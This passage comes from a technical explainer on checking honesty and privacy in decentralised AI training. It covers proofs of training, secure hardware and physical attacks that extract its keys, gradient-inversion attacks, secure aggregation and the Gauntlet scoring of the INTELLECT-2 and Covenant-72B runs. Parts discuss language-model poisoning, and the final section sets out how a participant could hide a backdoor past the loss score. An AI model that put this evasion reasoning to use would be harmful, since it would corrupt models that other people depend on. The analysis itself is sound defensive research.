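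The best measured proving time is for adapter fine-tuning, a limited kind of training in which the original weights stay fixed and the participant trains a small addition to them. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter consists of two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Checking a step took 7.6 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking a combined proof of 10,000 steps took 132 milliseconds.

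At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 training steps would take almost two days. A participant who trains for 500 steps between exchanges would need 2.3 hours to prove one update, even though only the adapter would have changed. The same work estimates that proving updates to all the weights involves about ten times as many equations.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers larger models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but its proving times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation. The sums leave out parts of a complete run, such as moving data between operations, and the inputs were synthetic numbers. The proving times are therefore estimates, whereas the adapter figure is a measured time per step.

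Proving a property of the finished model takes less computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation these proofs need does not depend on the number of training steps. Like other tests of usefulness, they would probably miss a backdoor.

### How secure hardware attests to a program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a program in a part of the machine that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip encrypts the program's memory, and it can sign a statement, the attestation, of which program it has loaded. For a training project, the process would work like this:

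1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The participant loads the project's training program into the protected area, and the processor computes a hash of it.
3. The project sends a fresh random number, so that the participant can't reuse an old attestation.
4. The processor signs the hash, the random number and a public key that the program has just generated.
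5. The project checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of its published program.
6. The program signs its updates with its own key, and the project accepts only updates with that signature.

On a machine with a graphics processor, both processors have to attest, because the main processor prepares the data and the graphics processor does most of the arithmetic.

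Secure hardware slows inference only slightly. In 2024, researchers led by Phala, a company that sells inference on secure hardware, benchmarked Nvidia's Hopper processors, the generation that includes the H100. The overhead was below 7% for most typical language-model requests and close to zero for large models and long texts. Most of it came from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor. The benchmark covered only inference, so it does not show how much training over the internet would slow down. A bigger obstacle for volunteer projects is that home graphics cards generally lack these security features.

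Secure hardware, however, requires everyone to trust the chip maker. Song notes that attestation depends on the vendor's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or memory traffic. Attestation also identifies only the program, so it is no better than repeating the computation at detecting poisoned data.

### When the attacker owns the machine

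Secure hardware is mainly sold to cloud customers, whose data sit in a guarded building. In decentralised training, the attacker may be the computer's owner, who can open its case. Three groups of attacks published in autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, exploited this kind of physical access.

The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks all use a small circuit board, called an interposer, placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, and Battering RAM's interposer cost about $50. TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix, extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000.

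The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted result. Someone who records the memory traffic can't read it directly but can see when a value repeats. By watching this traffic while the processor computed a signature, TEE.fail recovered the secret attestation keys of Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign an attestation for any program, including one that never ran in a protected area. TEE.fail also used forged attestations to make AI work appear to run under Nvidia's protection when it did not.

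The researchers showed this on machines under their own control and reported no cases of criminals using the method. Intel and AMD responded that their products' guarantees do not cover physical attacks. This exclusion may be reasonable for a cloud data centre, but physical attacks are the central threat in a project where strangers supply the machines. One stolen key could also support a Sybil attack, because its holder could sign for any number of nonexistent computers. Limiting each physical chip to one account would reduce this risk, but that account could still send false work.

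### Failures at private inference providers

In November 2026, several companies that use TEEs to keep customers' prompts private had security failures, none of which required opening a machine. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews three cases.

The first incident was discovered when the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attack also involved breaking into the company's monitoring dashboard. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the leak. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by repeating the attack on a protected server.

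NEAR AI had the protection switched on, but the company reported that an attacker ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November through a flaw in SGLang, the software that served its models. SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and a second flaw, in NEAR's own proxy, let an outside request reach them. The attestation had correctly identified the program, but the program was vulnerable. Volunteer auditors at the company teemoon had flagged the missing password in August but had not spotted the rest of the attacker's route.

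The third case is a design flaw with no known victim. Venice, which resells private inference, sends the key for encrypting each answer outside the encrypted part of the message. The researcher KTibow found that Venice's server rewrites this key on every request, so, according to Miller, an insider or an intruder could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

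These cases concern stolen prompts and answers, not false training work. But an attacker who can run code inside a protected machine, as at NEAR AI, could presumably also alter its results. The hash in an attestation describes the program as it was loaded and would not reveal a later takeover. Projects that rely on attestation therefore also need to audit the approved program. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 audit of a component called dstack.

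### The costs side by side

The table compares these figures with those for repeated work. Each ratio in the second column depends on the baseline in the third.

| Method | Measured cost | Compared with | What users must trust | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two providers and a referee (Verde) | 3.2 times the compute in total, or about 10 times with OPEN-1B's slowdown | One ordinary run: 32-bit for the first figure, optimised 16-bit for the second | At least one of the two providers | The exact computation took place |
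| Activation fingerprints (TOPLOC) | Checking takes about a fifth to a third as long | Writing the same text | A checker who holds the weights | The text and activations match the model |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times per GPU | Optimised 8-bit inference | Cryptography and the verifier's code | By default, the committed model ranks the final token first |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times, or about 90 times | Its own whole-number program, or optimised 8-bit inference | Cryptography and the verifier's code | The committed model produced every token |
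| FlashProve-Next | 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | No baseline | Cryptography, the verifier's code and the rounding limits | Less than about half of the computation is false |
| Proof of adapter fine-tuning | 16.8 seconds per step | No baseline | Cryptography and the verifier's code | Each step followed from the committed data and weights |
| Trusted execution environment | Under 7% | The same processor with protection off | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access | Which program the machine loaded |

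FlashProve's 72 to 94 times and Sable's 90 times are the most comparable figures, since both use optimised 8-bit inference as the baseline. The models, processors and text lengths still differ, and only FlashProve's figure includes the overhead of hiding the weights. Converting the two figures in seconds into ratios would require knowing how long the same work takes without a proof. TOPLOC's figure covers only the checker's work, while Verde's covers the whole job.

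A project can reduce the overhead of any of these checks by applying it to a random sample. If proofs have an overhead of 72 times, proving 5% of requests would add 3.6 times the ordinary compute. Repeating the same 5% on another machine would add only 0.05 times, or somewhat more if the machines have to round identically. Repetition is possible when the weights are public and some participants can run the model, and it then takes much less compute than proofs. Proofs are worth the extra compute mainly when the weights are private, as they might be for an expert whose owner won't share it, or when the people who need the assurance have no suitable hardware and trust nobody who does.

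## What privacy protection costs and how it hinders detection

Hospitals, banks and other owners of sensitive records may join decentralised training because their data stay on their own machines. But the updates they send contain information about the data, and the usual ways of protecting updates hide the numbers a detector needs to examine. Projects that train on public text can avoid this problem, since nobody needs to hide an update computed from a published dataset.

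### How an update reveals training data

Suppose a small model predicts a patient's risk as w₁ × age + w₂ × blood pressure + b. With squared error as the loss, the gradients for w₁, w₂ and b are 2 × error × age, 2 × error × blood pressure, and 2 × error. If a participant trains on one patient and sends the gradients (216, 720, 4), anyone who receives them can divide the first two numbers by the third to learn that the patient is 54 and has a blood pressure of 180.

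Larger batches and deeper networks mix the data, so attackers usually work by trial and error. They guess the training examples, compute the update that the guess would produce, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one. Researchers call this gradient inversion. It worked on images first, because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a word outright. It now works on text too. Feng, Chegne and Ma (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, recovered up to 92.9% of the private training data from a language model's gradients.

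Averaging the updates of many participants gives less protection than it seems to. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary participant can recover other people's exact sentences from the average alone:

1. The attacker subtracts the new shared model from the old one, which gives the average gradient, and then removes its own contribution.
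2. In many models, only words that occurred in the training text have a non-zero gradient in the input layer, so the attacker can list them.
3. A search assembles these words into candidate sentences, using the gradient and the model's own sense of which words fit together.
4. The attacker computes the gradient that each candidate would cause and keeps those that match the average.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the recovered sentences and searches again in what remains.

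In one test, four participants each contributed 32 sentences to an update of a 160-million-parameter model. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and repeated subtraction raised the total to 100, with no false ones. Recovery falls towards zero as the average covers more text, and the full method works only on models with a particular internal layout. The largest test covered about 65,000 tokens. Participants in a large language model project may process far more than that between exchanges, so the attack threatens small fine-tuning projects most.

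### What neighbours can see

In federated learning, only the server sees individual updates. Without a server, every participant sends its model directly to its neighbours, any of whom may be an attacker. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) challenged the common claim that removing the server improves privacy.

Researchers have found that an attacker with enough links can learn as much as a central server. Suppose a victim averages its model with those of the attacker and one other neighbour, and the attacker is also linked to that neighbour. If the three models have the values 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3, the attacker knows that the victim will start the next round at their average, 1.1. If the victim then sends 1.05, its training step was −0.05, and the attacker can try to reconstruct the data behind it.

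An active attacker can also choose the victim's model, picking parameters that make the victim's next update reveal more data. For example, if the victim averages three values and the other two are 1.0 and 1.3, the attacker can set the average to 5 by sending 12.7, because (12.7 + 1.0 + 1.3) / 3 = 5. Clipping of the kind used in ClippedGossip makes this attack harder but does not rule it out.

Pasquini and colleagues concluded that no pattern of links makes peer-to-peer learning more private than federated learning. When there are few links, each model is shaped mainly by its owner's data, and adding links gives an attacker more models to compare. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) objects that some of these results assume an attacker as powerful as a server, or victims with no honest neighbours within two steps. It also finds that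 models leak less when the network mixes them better.

A participant's data can leak even to participants it never communicates with. Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, hold the values 2, 5 and 11, and communicate only with their neighbours. In the first round, B sends A its value, 5. B then averages all three values and sends A the result, 6, in the second round. A can now work out that C holds 3 × 6 − 2 − 5 = 11. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) extended this reasoning to training. In a line of 31 participants, an attacker at one end reconstructed recognisable images from participants up to 28 steps away.

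The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew every link and weight in the network. Each participant held a single image, and training was nearly finished and used a very small step size, so gradients hardly changed between rounds.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation reveals the sum of the updates but none of the individual ones. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum. All sums wrap round at a fixed number, such as 100, so that a masked value looks completely random.

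Suppose three participants hold updates of 4, 7 and 2. Participants 1 and 2 share a mask of 30, participants 1 and 3 share one of 85, and participants 2 and 3 share one of 50.

| Participant | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 30 + 85 = 119 | 19 |
| 2 | 7 − 30 + 50 = 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 2 − 85 − 50 = −133 | 67 |

The values sent add up to 113, which wraps round to 13, the sum of the three updates. In practice, each pair of participants agrees on a short random seed and expands it into a separate mask for each parameter.

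If participant 3 drops out before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel. The other two values add up to 46, so 85 + 50 must be subtracted to get the correct total of 11. Participants therefore split their seeds into shares and exchange them beforehand, so that the others can rebuild the masks of anyone who drops out. But if participant 3 was only slow and its masked value of 67 arrives after this, the server can remove the masks and read the original value, 2. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to give each participant a second private mask.

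The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of participants, from 45 pairs for ten people to 499,500 for 1,000. In a later version of the protocol, each participant shares masks with only a few others, which reduces the server's work to the order of n log n for n participants. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) uses no masks. Participants split their updates into random shares and send them to a small committee, whose members each add up the shares they hold. For example, if only the last two digits of each sum are kept, 4 can be split into 61 and 43, and 7 into 90 and 17. One member's total is then 51 and the other's is 60, which together give 11, the sum of 4 and 7.

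The computation is fast for small models. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) reports less than 0.3 seconds per round on one processor core for a model with 454,922 parameters, not counting advance preparation. In rounds with dropouts or false messages, the central machine needs 2.4 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so 0.3 seconds would become about 13 hours for a model the size of Covenant-72B, although many cores could share the work.

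A peer-to-peer network can run the protocol separately in each neighbourhood, but then different participants learn different sums. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker with two accounts can exploit this. If the two accounts have the same neighbours, except that one also has the victim, the difference between their sums is the victim's update. This works even if secure hardware computes the sums. Dropouts are also harder to handle without a server. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) notes that more participants may drop out while the others are rebuilding masks, which forces another round of recovery.

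Attackers can also succeed with less convenient neighbourhoods. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of colluding participants who receive different weighted sums of the same hidden models. If one knows that a + b = 13 and another knows that a + 2b = 20, together they can deduce that a is 6 and b is 7. Real attackers may not know the weights, but they can use lattice reduction, a code-breaking method, to list possible ones because the weights are simple fractions.

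| Participants and links | Share colluding | Trials in which the list contained all the true weights | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 and 20 | 70% | 92% | 88 |
| 10 and 20 | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 and 40 | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 and 40 | 80% | 97% | 328 |

Knowing who is linked to whom shortens the list of candidates, and some wrong candidates still produced recognisable images. These attacks need a colluding majority, which would also defeat robust aggregation. But when links are few and run in only one direction, much smaller colluding groups can attack some participants.

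### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation does nothing to limit what the sum itself reveals. Differential privacy does, by adding noise. In the version that Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) use in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, each participant computes a separate gradient for every example in a batch and shortens any that are longer than a limit C:

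clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / ‖gradient‖)

With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The participant then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the result. Clipping limits how far one example can move the average, and the noise is large enough to hide a movement of that size.

The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For any set S of possible outputs,

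P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. If δ is negligible, including a patient's record can make any outcome at most 11% more likely at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 it can make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000 times, which is a very weak guarantee in the worst case. The noise required is roughly proportional to √T / (m × ε), where T is the number of training steps and m is the number of examples the participant holds. Halving ε therefore doubles the noise, as does training for four times as many steps.

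The loss of accuracy comes from adding noise to every parameter. If C is 1 and the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise in a model with a million parameters has a length of about 10, while the gradient it hides has a length of at most 1. Averaging over 100 participants reduces the noise to about 1, but with 100 million parameters it would still be about 10. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) cites research suggesting that larger models may need weaker privacy guarantees to remain equally useful.

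A trusted server could add noise once, after averaging the updates. With 100 participants, the average would then contain a tenth of the noise it would have if each participant added enough to protect its own update alone. Secure aggregation achieves the same reduction without a trusted server. Each participant can add a tenth of the usual noise, provided that nobody ever sees its individual update. The reduction is smaller in a peer-to-peer network. A participant that sums updates with four neighbours must add about 4.5 times as much noise as one that sums them with 99 others.

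When Shrikanth and colleagues added noise to the shared gradient, their attack recovered no sentences at any noise level they tried. Clipping without noise had no effect, and the attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. However, *TIGER* (2026) warns that some earlier attacks failed on noisy gradients because their filtering steps were fragile, so noise that stopped them may not stop later attacks.

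### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add numbers it cannot read. A toy version would hide x as 2ˣ. Multiplying 2³ by 2⁴ gives 2⁷, so the server can produce the encrypted sum of 3 and 4 without decrypting either. Real schemes use randomness and arithmetic that is hard to reverse, and only the holder of a secret key can read the total. If one party holds the whole key, the others must trust it not to decrypt individual updates.

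Encrypting more values takes more computation, so designers try to encrypt fewer. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) encrypts only the updates to small adapters, after removing some of the values in those updates. The adapters can have hundreds of times fewer parameters than the layers they modify.

Some secure aggregation protocols remove masks with a lighter form of homomorphic arithmetic. One of these, OPA, needs only one message from each participant per round. Mehmood and colleagues report that their committee-based protocol, DisAgg, is 4.6 times faster than OPA for 100,000 participants with updates of 100,000 numbers, partly because it avoids this arithmetic.

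### The conflict with detection

In the example of three participants, suppose participant 3 is malicious and changes its update from 2 to 60. After masking, it sends 25 instead of 67. Both numbers look random, so the server accepts either, and the total becomes 71. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and cannot stop anyone from submitting a malformed update. The median, Krum and the statistical detectors need to compare individual contributions, so they cannot work on the total alone.

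Differential privacy leaves individual updates visible, but its noise makes honest ones differ more. An attacker can then more easily hide a small shift within the normal variation, as in the attack by Baruch and colleagues. Momentum averages out some of the noise, but the noise needed for a given ε grows with the number of steps.

Detection can also weaken privacy. Pasquini and colleagues found that robust aggregation in a peer-to-peer network makes each participant rely more on its own model and less on its neighbours'. The models it sends out then contain more information about its data.

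### A limit on privacy, robustness and accuracy together

Allouah and colleagues proved in the trilemma paper how much accuracy a project must give up to have both privacy and robustness. There are n participants, of whom f are malicious. Each honest one holds m examples, the model has d parameters, and G measures how much the honest participants' gradients disagree. The error is the gap between the trained model's loss on honest data and the lowest possible loss. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is at least

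d / (ε² n m²) + (f / n) × 1 / (ε² m²) + (f / n) × G²

The term with d comes from privacy protection and is present even if every participant is honest. Tolerating attackers adds the term with G², with or without privacy protection, and this term matches the earlier result on participants with differing data. The middle term appears only when a project combines privacy protection with tolerance of attackers. Recruiting more participants shrinks the privacy term, but not the other two if the share of attackers stays the same.

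The joint cost equals the privacy cost multiplied by f / d. With ten attackers (f) and a million parameters (d), the joint cost is 100,000 times smaller than the privacy cost, so in principle making a private system robust adds little beyond the usual cost of robustness. But reaching this limit requires an aggregation rule that examines every possible group of n − f of the n participants and averages the group whose updates agree best. For 100 participants and ten attackers, there are about 17 trillion groups. Under the known guarantee for the coordinate-wise median, the joint cost is d times larger, which makes it f times the privacy cost, or ten times with ten attackers.

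The full lower bound applies only to very strict privacy. With 100 participants holding 1,000 examples each, ε would have to be below about 0.007. The proof for the matching algorithm covers only losses with a single lowest point, which excludes most neural networks.

The conflict also depends on whether participants trust the server. The bound assumes a server that follows the rules but tries to learn their data. Earlier research found that privacy and robustness strengthen each other when participants trust the server and only want to stop the finished model from revealing training examples, but a decentralised project usually has no trusted server.

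Participants can train a model nearly as accurate as one trained with a trusted server if each pair shares a secret random seed. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) uses these seeds to generate correlated noise for different participants and combines this with robust aggregation. The privacy guarantee holds even if malicious participants collude with the server.

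### Proving that a hidden update is within limits

A participant can also prove a property of its update while keeping the update hidden. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds zero-knowledge proofs to secure aggregation. Each participant commits to its update and proves that the update's length is at most a limit B. The server rejects any participant without a valid proof and learns only the sum of the updates.

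Such proofs rely on showing that a hidden number lies in a certain range. To prove that a number is between 0 and 15, a participant can write it as four binary digits, for example 11 = 8 + 0 + 2 + 1, and prove that each hidden digit b satisfies b × (1 − b) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Because the commitments can be added together like the updates, the server can check them against the masked values.

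Limiting the length of each update stops an attacker from overpowering everyone else. Lycklama and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 30 participants in each round. Without a limit, one attacker multiplied its update by 30 and made the model classify sevens as ones after a single round. A limit of 4.0 prevented this, since one participant could then move the average by at most 4/30, or 0.13. Without a limit, an attacker who took part in every round kept the backdoor working more than 95% of the time. A limit of 1.0 stopped this attack and hardly changed accuracy on normal digits.

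*EIFFeL* (2021) lets a project use other checks besides length and removes any update that fails. With 100 participants, 10% of them sending poisoned updates, it trained a digit classifier that was as accurate as one trained without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) report less than 80 seconds of computation per participant for an update of 250,000 numbers.

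If that time grew in proportion to the number of values in the update, an adapter with four million numbers would take about 21 minutes per round, and a full update to a model with 72 billion parameters would take nearly nine months. The added data grow more slowly than the computation because the size of RoFL's range proofs increases with the logarithm of the number of values checked, although the commitments still grow with the size of the update.

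### What a limit on length misses

Attacks on unusual inputs often stay within the limit on an update's length. When Lycklama and colleagues targeted only sevens written in the European style, or aeroplanes in one airline's colours, such limits were much less effective. Honest participants have many ordinary sevens in their data, so their updates correct a model that misreads those. They have few or no examples of the rare inputs, so their updates don't correct errors on them. Attackers usually choose rare triggers for backdoors for the same reason.

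The small, coordinated shifts that Baruch and colleagues describe would also stay within the limit, as would a free-rider's update of all zeros. Because the limit applies to each account, a Sybil attacker with ten accounts can move the average ten times as far as an attacker with one.

### Language models and networks without a server

Some aggregation rules need only limited information about the updates. Krum, for instance, uses the distances between them. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes a method that reveals certain distances to the server but no individual updates. Before applying Krum, the method averages each update with its nearest neighbours to cope with differences in participants' data. If b participants are malicious and z are curious and pool what they see, the total number of participants must exceed both 3b and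 2(z + b). With 10 malicious and 20 curious participants, the total must be at least 61.

The method also works for fine-tuning language models, where a full gradient would be too large to process this way. Participants instead measure how the loss changes when they move all the parameters slightly in a random direction. They can send a few of these measurements instead of billions of numbers, but each gives little information about the best direction, so training may need many more steps.

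Participants in large projects often save bandwidth by sending only the biggest changes in an update. Ordinary masks would undo this saving, because a masked zero looks like any other number and would have to be sent too. *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) solves this problem without a server, but participants must first exchange an amount of secret information that grows with the size of the full update. The scheme protects privacy but does not check whether the updates are honest.

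A stronger proof would cover the training step itself. *VeriLoRA* (2025) does this for adapter fine-tuning on models with billions of parameters, without revealing the data or the weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists VeriLoRA's proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per step, or 17 to 35 hours for 500 steps. The proof would expose an update that did not come from real training, such as one where a free-rider submits only zeros. It would not detect poisoned data, and neither would repeating the training. Because the data stays secret, nobody else could search it for poison.

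## What live public training runs show

Most of the attacks described so far took place in experiments, where the researchers chose who would cheat and how. A few projects have opened real training runs to strangers. These runs show which checks are practical at full scale, but they are weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody knows which participants were dishonest.

### INTELLECT-2

In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The company started from an existing open model, QwQ-32B, and used reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics and programming. Strangers could offer their machines to write answers, which took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training. The company kept control of everything else, using its own machines to update the weights, send them out through relay servers, assign the work and check the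 results. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against letting contributors pass the weights to one another, partly because this would have revealed their internet addresses to possible attackers.

The validators applied these checks to the answers:

- The activations had to match the assigned model, which the validators tested with TOPLOC fingerprints.
- Each answer had to reach the maximum length or finish with the token that marks the end of a text. The model also had to give that final token a probability above 10%, so that contributors couldn't save effort by cutting answers short.
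- The probabilities of the chosen tokens had to follow the pattern of text that the model had written itself. If a contributor wrote the answers with a smaller model and used the large one only to compute fingerprints, too many tokens would have a probability near zero.
- The questions had to match a random seed, which was the contributor's address multiplied by the training step, plus the number of files the contributor had already submitted in that step.
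- Reported rewards and advantages had to fall within set limits.
- The file had to have the right format, so that it would not crash the training program.

Prime Intellect penalised contributors whose files failed the checks and expelled them from the run. Computing fingerprints slowed contributors by about 1%. Validators examined only a random sample and usually finished within a minute.

The limits on rewards are a weak check because a contributor can report a reward of 1 for a wrong answer and stay within them. None of the listed checks recomputes the reward, and for programming problems the contributors' own machines ran the tests. The check on token probabilities might also miss the inserted phrases that Blagoev and colleagues later used, since a few improbable tokens hardly change the pattern of an answer thousands of tokens long.

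INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on a competition mathematics test, against 76.6 for QwQ-32B, but scored slightly lower than QwQ-32B on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how many files failed the checks or whether any were malicious. They thank 18 contributors by name or pseudonym, and two of the pseudonyms match names on their own team, so the test of open participation was fairly small.

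### How Gauntlet scores an update

Outside participants in INTELLECT-2 did not update the model's weights directly. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI-related work in its own token, TAO, hosted more open training runs. It is divided into subnets, each with its own task and payment rules. Covenant AI, formerly Templar, trained models on Subnet 3, where participants sent updates to the whole model.

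The company's scoring system, Gauntlet, pays for useful updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes the procedure for each round:

1. Participants upload their updates to cloud folders that everyone can read, within a short time window.
2. A validator runs quick checks on many of the participants.
3. The validator picks a few participants at random and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss on a small random sample of text.
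4. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that participant for training.
5. It ranks these few participants and adjusts their long-term ratings.
6. It publishes scores, which determine the payments, and a list of the participants whose updates will count.

The measurement in step 3 is

loss score = loss before the update − loss after a scaled-down version of the update

If the loss on the random sample falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the loss score is 0.003. These scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a participant who does nothing differently, but the ranking within a round is more reliable. The validator therefore feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which works even if each participant takes part in only some of the comparisons.

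Step 4 is meant to expose copying. Because everyone can read the folders, a participant could download somebody else's update and submit it before the window closes. An update should lower the loss most on the text that produced it. If a participant trained on the assigned text, the loss there might fall by 0.006, compared with 0.003 on random text. For a copied update, the copier's assigned text is no different from any other text, so either measurement is equally likely to come out higher. The validator keeps a running average:

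μ_new = γ × μ_old + (1 − γ) × (+1 if the assigned text improved more, −1 if it improved less)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average changes. An honest participant's μ should stay above zero, while a copier's stays close to zero. The final score is μ multiplied by the long-term rating, so a copier earns very little.

The quick checks look for late submissions, wrong formats and copies of the model that are out of sync with the validator's. For the sync check, each participant reports two values from every block of parameters, and the validator compares them with its own copy. In the original design, each round moved every parameter up or down by one fixed step, so an average gap of two steps means that the participant is roughly two rounds behind. An average gap of more than three steps, or failure of any other quick check, reduces μ by a quarter. After four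 failures in a row, μ is 32% of its original value.

Payments are proportional to the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score in the group. This is meant to defend against Sybil attacks by making one strong account more profitable than many weak ones. If the lowest score is zero, an account with a score of 10 receives 100 shares of the payment, while ten accounts with a score of 1 receive ten shares in total. But this works only if splitting the hardware between accounts lowers their scores enough. If a tenth of the hardware still earned more than about 32% of the full score, ten accounts would together receive more than a single account using all the hardware.

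### The first open trial

Covenant AI first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register. Validators compared five participants per round, and the 15 participants with the highest scores contributed to the average. According to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, the run used about 200 graphics processors.

The finished model scored within one percentage point of a conventionally trained one on three standard tests. In the first half of the run, its loss fell faster than the conventional model's, which suggests that some participants tried to earn more by processing more data than the standard program required. In separate simulations, a participant who trained on twice as much data correctly received a higher rating and one who was three rounds behind received a lower one, but neither was malicious.

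Learn Bittensor recounts that a real attacker had already disrupted the subnet on Christmas Day, presumably in 2024, by sending updates containing very large values, and that the developers spent 48 hours repairing the damage. Ratings can't prevent such an attack, because one huge update can ruin the average before the sender's rating falls. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, participants therefore divided every update by its own length before averaging. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* reports that this greatly reduced the effect of faulty and malicious participants, but gives no figures.

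Rescaling leaves an update's direction unchanged, so an attacker among the 15 still controls a fifteenth of the average. The validator may also not test the attacker in a given round. If it compares five of 25 active participants, any one participant escapes the loss test in 80% of rounds. The same paper lists malicious behaviour that the scores miss as a remaining risk.

### Covenant-72B

The next large run began in September 2025 and produced Covenant-72B, which the company announced in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then took about 70 seconds to exchange compressed updates. Lidin and colleagues measured its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, at 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. Clark (2026) wrote in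 the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024.

Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors. At least 70 different accounts contributed during the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a minimum for the number of participants because accounts can change hands, but the number of independent participants could have been smaller because one owner can hold several accounts.

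They also changed the rescaling rule to adjust updates relative to their median length. If five updates have lengths of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 500, the median is 1.0, and the last update shrinks to about that length.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted, which left about 46,000 updates unused over roughly 6,190 rounds. The run accepted at most 20 updates per round, so an average of at least 4.4 of the 7.5 unused updates per round would have been left out even if all of them had been good. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet also filtered out updates that seemed poor or copied, but they do not say how many, or how many were malicious, so the unused updates cannot be counted as blocked attacks.

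The run therefore shows that strangers can train a large model together under this system while participants come and go. It is not evidence that the system can resist a determined attacker, because there may not have been one, and Lidin and colleagues did not add attackers of their own to measure the damage. Someone with enough hardware to run ten strong accounts could have held half of the 20 places.

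### Would the loss score reveal a backdoor?

A loss score, like other tests on ordinary text, would probably miss a backdoor. A malicious participant could train properly on the assigned text and mix in some poisoned documents. The update would lower the loss on random text and lower it further on the assigned text, so it would pass both tests. Adding other data does not break the rules, since Gauntlet's designers wanted participants to improve on the standard training program and gave extra data as an example of how to do so.

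One participant's text for a single round of Covenant-72B could easily have held the 250 poisoned documents used in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Each participant processed 30 × 192 = 5,760 passages of up to 2,048 tokens per round. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, so they would have made up only about 4% of that text.

It is less clear whether the backdoor would survive. The other 16 or so updates would dilute it, and the compression keeps only 64 of every 4,096 values in an update. However, participants save what the compression leaves out and add most of it to their next update, so a persistent attacker would lose little. Honest updates might not correct a backdoor with a rare trigger. Neither paper on Gauntlet tests such an attack. Lidin and colleagues evaluated the finished model with standard benchmarks and sample conversations, which would probably miss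 a backdoor too.

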